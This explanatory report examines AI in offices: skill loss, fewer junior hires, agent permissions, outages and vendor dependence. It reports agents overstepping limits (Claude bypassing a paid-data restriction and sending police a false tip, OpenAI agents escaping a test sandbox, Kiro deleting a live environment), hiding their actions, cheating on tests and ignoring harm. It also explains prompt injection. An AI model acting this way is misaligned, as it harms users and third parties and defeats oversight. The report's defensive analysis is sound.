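In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a skill while AI helps them with the work. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. A random half could ask for help from an AI assistant that could write complete, correct answers. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. They then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, read code and explain concepts.

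The AI users' average score was 50%, and the others' was 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users weren't significantly faster, though all 26 of them finished both programs and four of the others ran out of time. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more mistakes while programming and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this helped them learn. Finding errors is also the part of the quiz most like reviewing an agent's work.

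The AI users' scores varied widely with how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
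| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people in the last row handed over the coding much as the four in the first row did, but they spent four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. Two people are far too few to make this difference reliable. Nobody assigned participants to these groups, so those who asked follow-up questions may be people who learn more whatever tool they use.

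The experiment lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, an old model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat does, because people would not have to think about what to ask. That seems likely for someone who delegates a whole task, though an agent might also free enough time to study the result.

Their pilot studies suggest that employers may struggle to make staff practise without AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved this by moving to another recruitment site and recording participants' screens, but few employees would welcome screen recording as part of their training.

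### Answers and explanations

Newer experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps or harms learning on average. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In a supervised trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI improved people's work at the time but lowered their unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, which would put an average person at about the 34th percentile.

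The results look less contradictory when people are grouped by what they asked for. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains went mainly to people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they stopped using it. In the larger set, the harm was concentrated among people who requested solutions instead of hints. This matches the pattern among the programmers and has the same weakness, because participants in all three cases chose how to use the tool. An experiment that randomly assigned people to ask for either explanations or answers would be more convincing.

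*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested skills outside programming. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, then alone again. In the last round, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, while people who hadn't asked solved 3.86, about 13% more. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so the raw difference doesn't show that using AI made them slower. A firmer finding is that performance with AI systematically overestimated what people could do without it. For managers, polished reports that a new employee wrote with AI are therefore poor evidence that the employee could spot a bad one.

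Some older experiments used tasks closer to office work. Shen and Tamkin cite one in which AI helped people write better performance reviews, welcome emails and the like, but the improvement disappeared when they next worked alone. They kept the skills they already had but learned nothing new, which matters little for someone who will always have the tool and never has to judge its work.

On this evidence, the coordinator, who asks her agent for a finished report, will learn little from it unless she takes a few minutes to ask how the agent treated refunds and why the total fell. But these experiments tested how people acquire skills. Bainbridge also argued that experts lose skills they already have, and none of the experiments followed experienced workers long enough to test this.

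### What Anthropic's engineers feared

Anthropic's programmers were among the first people to delegate much of their work for months. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Survey respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of it. Some may have taken the phrase to mean work that needs no checking, which would almost guarantee a low figure.

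Several engineers worried that supervising Claude gave them less practice at the coding skills they needed to supervise it, a problem the company called the "paradox of supervision". One said that debugging a hard problem by hand used to involve reading a lot of code that turned out to be irrelevant, but that this reading was how people learned how the system worked. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something from a very talented junior, and thought it took experience to see the danger. A few engineers solved some problems without AI to keep up their skills, much as Bainbridge had recommended for plant operators.

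Others were relaxed about losing skills. One said the skills they had lost could come back if needed, and another said they had lost only minor ones, such as making charts. These are self-assessments from a survey that was not anonymous, and nobody tested whether the respondents' debugging had got worse.

The survey describes a stage before Anthropic's agents worked longer hours than its staff. Those hours don't directly show whether the answer about full delegation has changed, because a person may still check an agent's afternoon of work line by line. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's hiring managers had come to put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise.

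Data on Anthropic's customers offers better evidence on whether skill still matters. The company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. Novices at the task succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When something went wrong, novices abandoned the session with no code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

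Knowledge of the task helped, not knowledge of programming. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert here if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must follow. In sessions that produced code, people outside software succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 34% for software workers.

Claude rated both the users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts, which probably exaggerates the connection between them. Someone who states precisely what to check looks more expert and also leaves more evidence that the work passed. If the connection is real, it is partly good news. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a company may not need every reviewer to be an expert. Reviewers do need a working grasp of the task, which the programmers who delegated everything in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had failed to acquire.

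### Fewer workers aged 22 to 25

People usually get that working grasp in a junior job. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account on a Chinese financial news site, juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and Anthropic's customers described reduced hiring more often than layoffs. Finding out whether this is happening across the economy requires records from firms that don't sell AI.

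Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could help with or take over their tasks, then tracked employment from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both sides had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed side would have ended with 89, which is 19% fewer than the other side's 110. A year earlier, this gap was 15%.

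Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in these jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than others. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly work with it.

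This evidence is consistent with AI replacing junior work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say it doesn't establish the cause. Their exposure ratings describe what a language model could do in an occupation, not what any employer has delegated. They list several other problems themselves.

Education may account for much of the gap. Employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points when the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points when they also allowed for interest rates and working from home. Neither of these smaller figures is clearly different from zero. Perhaps graduates were having a bad few years for other reasons. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so allowing for education may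 also remove part of AI's real effect. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which education alone doesn't easily explain.

The exposed occupations had also followed a different path during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, but by November 2022 they had returned to about their earlier relative position. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when technology firms are excluded. The ADP sample may exaggerate the gap because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a smaller one. The researchers' summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation.

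Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. This is compatible with the fall in young workers' employment in the ADP payroll data, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample and barely affect an average for all ages. Unemployment statistics also don't count a graduate who never got a first accounting job as an unemployed accountant.

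### The same decline in Denmark

Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which employers had taken up chatbots. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. All worked in one of 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, legal work and customer support. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs.

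Researchers found the same decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but firms that adopted chatbots were not driving it. Hiring of young people changed by the same amount at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots as at workplaces that didn't. Chatbot users' pay and hours hadn't changed measurably, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

This evidence weighs heavily against the idea that employers cut junior jobs because AI was already doing the work, at least up to December 2024, when the records end. The American gap had also begun to open by then. The evidence is much less relevant to agents, which few offices had at the time. By April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers at Anthropic had told the company they had hired fewer people because of AI, 华尔街见闻 reports.

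The groups in the Danish comparison also overlap, because about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for their job even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that comparing adopters with other firms can also miss the effects of expected AI use. An employer may leave a junior post empty because it expects AI to do the work next year. The belief that delegation is the new normal would then reduce junior hiring before the employer had delegated anything.

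Humlum and Vestergaard found one hopeful sign for people starting their careers. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have moved into a new occupation, particularly IT support and office work, where employers don't insist on formal qualifications. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. AI may have let them do work they hadn't trained for, or ambitious people may be quicker both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

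### Where the next reviewers come from

Whatever caused the fall in junior hiring, its effect on checking would take years to appear. Suppose an insurer needs 40 people who can properly review claims decisions. Four leave each year, a beginner needs five years to become a competent reviewer, and half of all beginners quit before then. The insurer has to hire eight beginners a year to keep 40 reviewers. If it cuts this to four, the number of reviewers stays the same for five years, because beginners hired before the cut are still finishing their training. After that, only two new reviewers a year replace the four who leave, and ten years after the cut the insurer has 30. If it then went back to hiring eight beginners a year, the extra beginners would need another five years to become reviewers.

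The cut would do no harm if agents improved so much that 30 reviewers were enough. The insurer would have to make the cut years before it knew whether they would be, but it would save on salaries immediately.

A company could also hire reviewers whom other companies have trained. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said Anthropic was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. This works for an employer that can offer higher pay than its competitors, but someone has to employ these people while they develop that intuition. A company that trains beginners pays for the training and may lose them to a competitor just as they become useful, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others.

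AI might shorten the five years. One senior engineer in Anthropic's 2025 survey was sad that juniors came with fewer questions, but thought the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Another employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. The risk is that a junior asks only the questions they know to ask, whereas a colleague might mention unprompted that the northern region is always late.

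So far, companies have done little to address this directly. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic has begun setting up an early-warning system and internal transfers. But Anthropic concedes in its own report that no single company can solve the wider problem of shrinking entry-level work.

Reviewing AI drafts together is a more practical form of training. A junior and a senior each mark the errors in a draft separately, then compare their lists. The junior learns what they missed and why it mattered, which approving drafts would not teach them. The experiments on explanations suggest this could work, but none tested it, and it takes time from the senior reviewers, who are already the bottleneck.

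The coordinator could keep up her own skills in less time by making one report in four by hand. A report takes her an hour by hand and 28 minutes with the agent, so she would give up 32 of the 128 minutes she would otherwise save each month. If a junior colleague makes that report instead, the junior learns the job. If the agent also produces its usual version, comparing the two totals will reveal a missing region that neither of them would have noticed by reading the agent's report.

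## What can go wrong when an agent acts inside company systems?

An agent that makes a mistake while acting inside company systems may change a record or send a message before anyone checks its work, whereas a mistake in a draft does no damage until somebody uses the draft. Suppose the sales coordinator asks her agent to remove duplicate orders before it totals the week's sales. A customer deliberately ordered the same part twice on Tuesday, but the agent deletes the second order and the warehouse never ships it. When she made the report by hand, she deleted duplicates from an exported spreadsheet, so the same mistake would have made her total wrong but left the order database unchanged.

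How much damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. *Excessive permissions* are those that the task doesn't require. An agent that inherits the coordinator's permissions may have many of these, such as the right to edit contracts and delete shared folders. She has had those rights for years without causing trouble, because she would never think of using most of them to make a report. An agent might use them to get past an obstacle. It also works faster than she does. Someone deleting files by hand may notice a problem after the first few, but an agent would have deleted thousands by then.

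Agents also read text written by outsiders, such as customers' emails, invoices and web pages. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read. Salbego (2026) explains in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* that the attack is indirect if the instructions are in something the agent retrieves, such as a document or a support ticket. The coordinator may never see the message that redirected her agent.

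Willison, the programmer and blogger, uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. If any one of these is missing, an attacker can't use the agent to steal data this way, although the agent could still delete the wrong file. The coordinator's agent has all three as soon as she lets it read the customer inbox.

### Agents that don't stop

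Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one July test, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that the tip was marked as spam.

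Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. An office agent could do the same without any attacker involved. For example, if the northern region's figures are locked on Friday morning, the agent might use last week's to finish the task.

In a more serious case in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test that should have kept them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, but gives no figure for what the attack cost. Agents in such tests are told to break into systems, so the case is a poor guide to how an agent would behave when asked for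 a sales report. It does show that an employer can't assume an agent will stay inside the environment it is confined to.

METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or hide what it had done. The catalogue can't show how common such behavior is, because nobody counts the jobs that went normally.

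### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, one service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter and linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to the report, as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

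Amazon disputed this account. In a statement printed in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

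The two accounts are compatible, because the access settings made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a system that customers were using. Amazon has a reason to blame the settings because it sells Kiro, and readers can't judge the unnamed employees' motives.

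The known harm was modest. Customers in part of mainland China couldn't use a billing tool for half a day, and neither side estimated the financial loss. A second incident involving AI tools did not affect a customer-facing service. Cloud services also fail for reasons unrelated to agents. An AWS outage in October 2025 took many customers' apps and websites offline for 15 hours.

### EchoLeak and after

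In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's internal data by emailing one of its employees. The employee didn't have to click a link or do anything else. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

Copilot was mostly an assistant at the time, so an attacker could try to extract information but had few actions to hijack. An agent such as Microsoft's Cowork can take more actions that an attacker could hijack.

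Models have become better at ignoring injected instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model scored 99.99% when the conflicting instructions came directly and 97.13% when they came through outside material (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The second figure matters more for an agent that reads email. If it means that 2.87% of attacks succeed, and each attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker who sends 24 emails has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50). Attackers could improve their odds by learning from failed attempts, though repeated attempts might also be noticed.

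The choice of model greatly affects how often attacks succeed. The security startup Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attempts in November 2026 succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant.

Cross also cites an IBM estimate that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. IBM sells security services, and an average of breaches leaves out failed attacks and flaws repaired in time, such as EchoLeak. A company can't estimate its losses by multiplying that figure by the number of suspicious emails it receives.

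### How often agents cheat

An agent can also do the wrong thing even when it has the right permissions and no attacker is involved. Gray Swan's tracker measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent finds a shortcut that only makes a task look complete. In one example, Faisal writes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

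Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 such scenarios and ran each variant five times. The results, as of early December 2026, differ enormously.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
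| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between neighbouring models may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could be nearly as good as Astra or nearly as bad as the best Gemini 4 model, but it is clearly better than Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Opus 5, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

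These percentages don't predict how many of the coordinator's reports will be dishonest. Gray Swan chose scenarios to test whether agents cheat, so the scenarios probably offer more opportunities to cheat than a weekly report does. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the data, so outsiders can at least look for favouritism.

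A low cheating score doesn't guarantee security either. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating but were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection. An employer whose agent reads customers' emails might therefore reasonably choose a different model from an employer whose agent tidies shared folders.

All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity exercises tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI uses the word "cheat" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive, and warns that cheating could mislead users where success is hard to verify. Success is hard to verify in much office work, including the coordinator's report.

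### Why a team of agents checks less

A company may divide a large job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of Claude agents with a single agent running on the same model. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. In their standard team for software tasks, a project-manager agent split the work among eight coding agents, each writing one part of a program.

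One program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test used 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but doing both was impossible. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients. Even if all 27 have sepsis, the average cost is (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

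Programs built by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But on another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. An employer therefore can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

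Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and check what it did to patients. When they did find harm, they more often ignored it, excused it or passed it to another agent. On the sepsis task, the average gap shrank from 24 percentage points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. But on the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. A language model did the labelling, so some labels may be wrong.

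The agents had reasons beyond carelessness to stay within their assigned tasks. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and staying within a task is often safer, because an agent that fixes whatever it dislikes could delete another team's files. But if eight agents all stay within their own parts, nobody checks the work as a whole.

Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably solve this, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This supports giving each agent's work a single owner who can act on what they find.

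The coordinator could easily have the same problem with three agents, one to fetch the orders, one to write the report and one to send it. The writing agent might notice that the northern region is missing and assume the fetching agent had a reason to leave it out. She could make one agent responsible for comparing the finished report with the order database before it goes out. However, the study tested only Claude models, and its software tasks forced a choice between safety and cost that a sales report rarely involves. On a set of consulting proposals, several models showed only small gaps.

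### Tools the employer never approved

An employer can't limit an agent that it doesn't know about. If the coordinator pastes customer orders into a chatbot on her own account, the company has no record of what she shared and can't control how long the chatbot's supplier keeps it. If she connects her work mailbox to an agent she found online, the agent gets whatever permissions she accepted.

Nobody has a good count of this shadow AI. In the surveys from the winter of 2025–26, the share of American workers who used generative AI was 9 percentage points higher than the share whose firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. If both figures were right, at least 9% of workers used AI at a firm that said it didn't. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives gives a much higher figure for AI use by firms, which lowers that minimum to zero. Neither calculation includes people who use their own chatbot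 instead of the one their employer provides, so the true share could be well above 9%.

An older figure, from Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 Work Trend Index survey, is much higher: 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Many employers had no approved tool then, so some of these people would have had no other way to use AI. The figure is also a share of AI users, not of all workers.

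Staff who use unapproved AI tools have some of the same reasons as the employees at APEX who wrote their own programs instead of waiting for the official programmers. The approved tool may be worse than the one they use at home, or a security review may not finish before their deadline. People who want to keep the time they save for themselves also have a reason to use a tool their employer can't monitor. A mandate to use AI can push people towards whatever tool is easiest to get, especially if the approved one can't do the work they need done.

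Security vendors publish much more alarming numbers, which can be accurate but misleading. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees open an unapproved AI website at least once in a month, and 20 of them paste in customer data. A vendor could truthfully report that 60% of staff use shadow AI, although the serious problem involves only 2%. Vendors also usually collect this data from their own customers, who may have bought the product because they already had a problem. The numbers can also be too low, because software on company laptops can't detect an employee photographing a contract with their own phone.

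A vendor's data are better for finding out which tools staff use than for estimating how many companies are in danger. If half the unapproved use at a company is translation, buying a translation tool will probably reduce that use more than another warning would.

### What official guidance recommends

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage a successful attack can do. Singapore's IMDA recommends that companies limit each agent to the access it needs, require approval before risky actions, monitor what the agent does, and give it its own identity, linked to a person or department.

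Giving an agent its own identity shows who did what and lets the employer shut the agent off without locking out the coordinator. If the agent uses her account instead, the company's records may show that she deleted the orders. At AWS, Kiro had its operator's permissions, so a mistake in the operator's access also applied to the agent.

The evidence is better for blocking an action than for telling an agent not to take it. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security firm Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity exercises. The strictest instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so they are well worth including. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more often with an anti-cheating instruction than without one. Some cheating also moved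 from searching the web to probing the test's own systems, so a rule against one shortcut may lead an agent to another.

In a smaller test described in *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) tried prompt injection on six models behind one access boundary and reported that nothing left the company. This is one practitioner's test, and a determined attacker might have found a gap. But an agent can't leak a file it can't access, even if a prompt injection succeeds. Cogent, which sells security, also argues in *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* for enforcing limits outside the model, to supplement the model's safety training.

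Logs usually help only after an incident, and someone has to read them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The search found three but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A second, much wider search found no others as severe. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only in October, more than eleven weeks after Claude sent it. Most employers have far fewer people who know how to search transcripts, though they also have fewer transcripts to search.

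An approval requirement only works if it is enforced. Amazon normally required two people to approve Kiro's changes, but the outage happened anyway because of the broader access. Amazon has since added "numerous safeguards", according to TechRadar, but outsiders can't tell whether they work unless the company publishes how often similar incidents occur.

For the Friday report, the coordinator's employer could give the agent its own account that can read one table of orders, write to one folder and email only the head of sales. The agent then could not email the customer list to a stranger, even if a customer's message contained a hidden instruction to do so, and it could not delete an order it mistook for a duplicate. It could still leave the northern region out of a total, because limiting its permissions does not prevent mistakes in the report itself.

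## How dependent do organisations become on AI and its suppliers?

Even an agent with carefully limited access can stop working, become too expensive, or be cut off because of a dispute between its supplier and a government. How much this would harm the sales coordinator's work depends on what she relies on. If she relies on one supplier, she is stuck only until she can use another. If she relies on the instructions and connections built around her agent, she may need weeks to rebuild them elsewhere. And if her company relies on AI itself, because nobody there can make the report without it, contracts with three suppliers won't help when all three are unavailable.

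### Two hours without Claude

Claude had a significant disruption from 14:23 to 16:27 UTC on Tuesday 29 September 2026, according to NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026). That was late morning in New York and late afternoon in London. *Claude Outage Disrupts AI Services, Raises Crypto Concerns* (Jones, 2026) says the outage affected Claude's website, Claude Code, Anthropic's Cowork agent, and the connections through which other companies' software uses the model.

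It is hard to say what work stopped, because Anthropic's public notice gave little more than the times. Someone chatting with Claude would have noticed at once, but failures in automated jobs are harder to spot. NoCrash writes that the owners of these jobs often find out from a customer, or from a backlog of failed runs hours later. NoCrash sells monitoring, so it has a reason to stress this, but usually nobody is watching a scheduled agent. If the coordinator is at her desk when her agent fails, she can make the report by hand in an hour, but if she is out visiting a customer, the head of sales doesn't get a report.

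A two-hour outage is a nuisance for most office work. If one happened during working hours every month, a full-time employee would lose about 1% of the time they could use the tool.

Published outage totals can make a supplier look much less reliable than it is. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) gives a duration of 115 hours, but that figure combines several faults. One affected people signing up with Apple on the iPhone app, who could use Google or email instead. Another caused errors in two Claude models, and Anthropic deployed a fix 13 minutes after announcing the problem.

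A customer can also lose access even when the model itself is working. On 2 December, Anthropic was slow to apply credits that customers had bought, so some remained blocked after paying, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026).

### How Uber used up its AI budget

Uber's technology chief said in April 2026 that the company had already spent its AI budget for the year. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) says this took one quarter, while a Chinese column, *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026), says it took four months. Mills also calls it the IT budget at one point, which would be much larger. Uber hasn't published the amount, so we know only that it spent far more than it had planned.

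Uber encouraged staff to use AI as much as possible, partly with a leaderboard. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, with exceptions on request. The software company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, so a $1,500 cap would probably affect only heavy users.

Mills reports that Uber's weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold from February to August, while its total AI spending had been stable since April. Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models, limited the length of sessions and showed engineers the cost of each session. With the same model, 1,000 requests cost nearly 34% less than at the April peak. That saving would pay for only about 50% more requests, so the rest of the growth must have happened before April or been paid for by using cheaper models.

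Uber's own figures suggest that a large company can become less dependent on any one supplier's prices while depending more on AI. Agents now submit more than 70% of Uber's code changes.

Other companies have had similar surprises. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, 赵 says in *企业AI账单失控* that Walmart ended unlimited use of a tool that makes spreadsheets and presentations. 赵 explains that many employees had used AI through flat-rate subscriptions or capped trials, which hid the cost of heavy use until companies gave agents to everyone.

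The same article says an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. At $856 per developer, that would cover AI use by about 584,000 developers. The story may be true if automated jobs ran unchecked, but without the company's name it is a poor guide to what other employers should expect.

Heavy use can also bring diminishing returns. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) cites data from the software platform Jellyfish in which the developers who used AI most produced twice as much at ten times the cost. At that rate, if the first unit of work costs $100 in AI, the second costs $900, which may still be cheaper than hiring another developer. A finance director at the travel company Priceline compared AI tools to crack cocaine because suppliers let customers try them and the customers then become dependent.

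### When a government removes the supplier

Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

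In August, a federal judge in California found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. But the Pentagon had also relied on a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld its use of that law by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

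The majority held that a company's motives don't matter under this law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that a supplier could now count as a risk for enforcing limits it had openly written into its contract. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, which would benefit from a narrower reading. Judge Henderson, who dissented, also thought Congress meant the law for hostile actors who use deception.

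After losing Claude, some of its users at the Pentagon went back to Excel to search large sets of data, Air Force Times (2026) reported in March. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. The software company Palantir had used Claude Code to build parts of a military intelligence system, and one source said the company would have to rebuild some of them. The head of a government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

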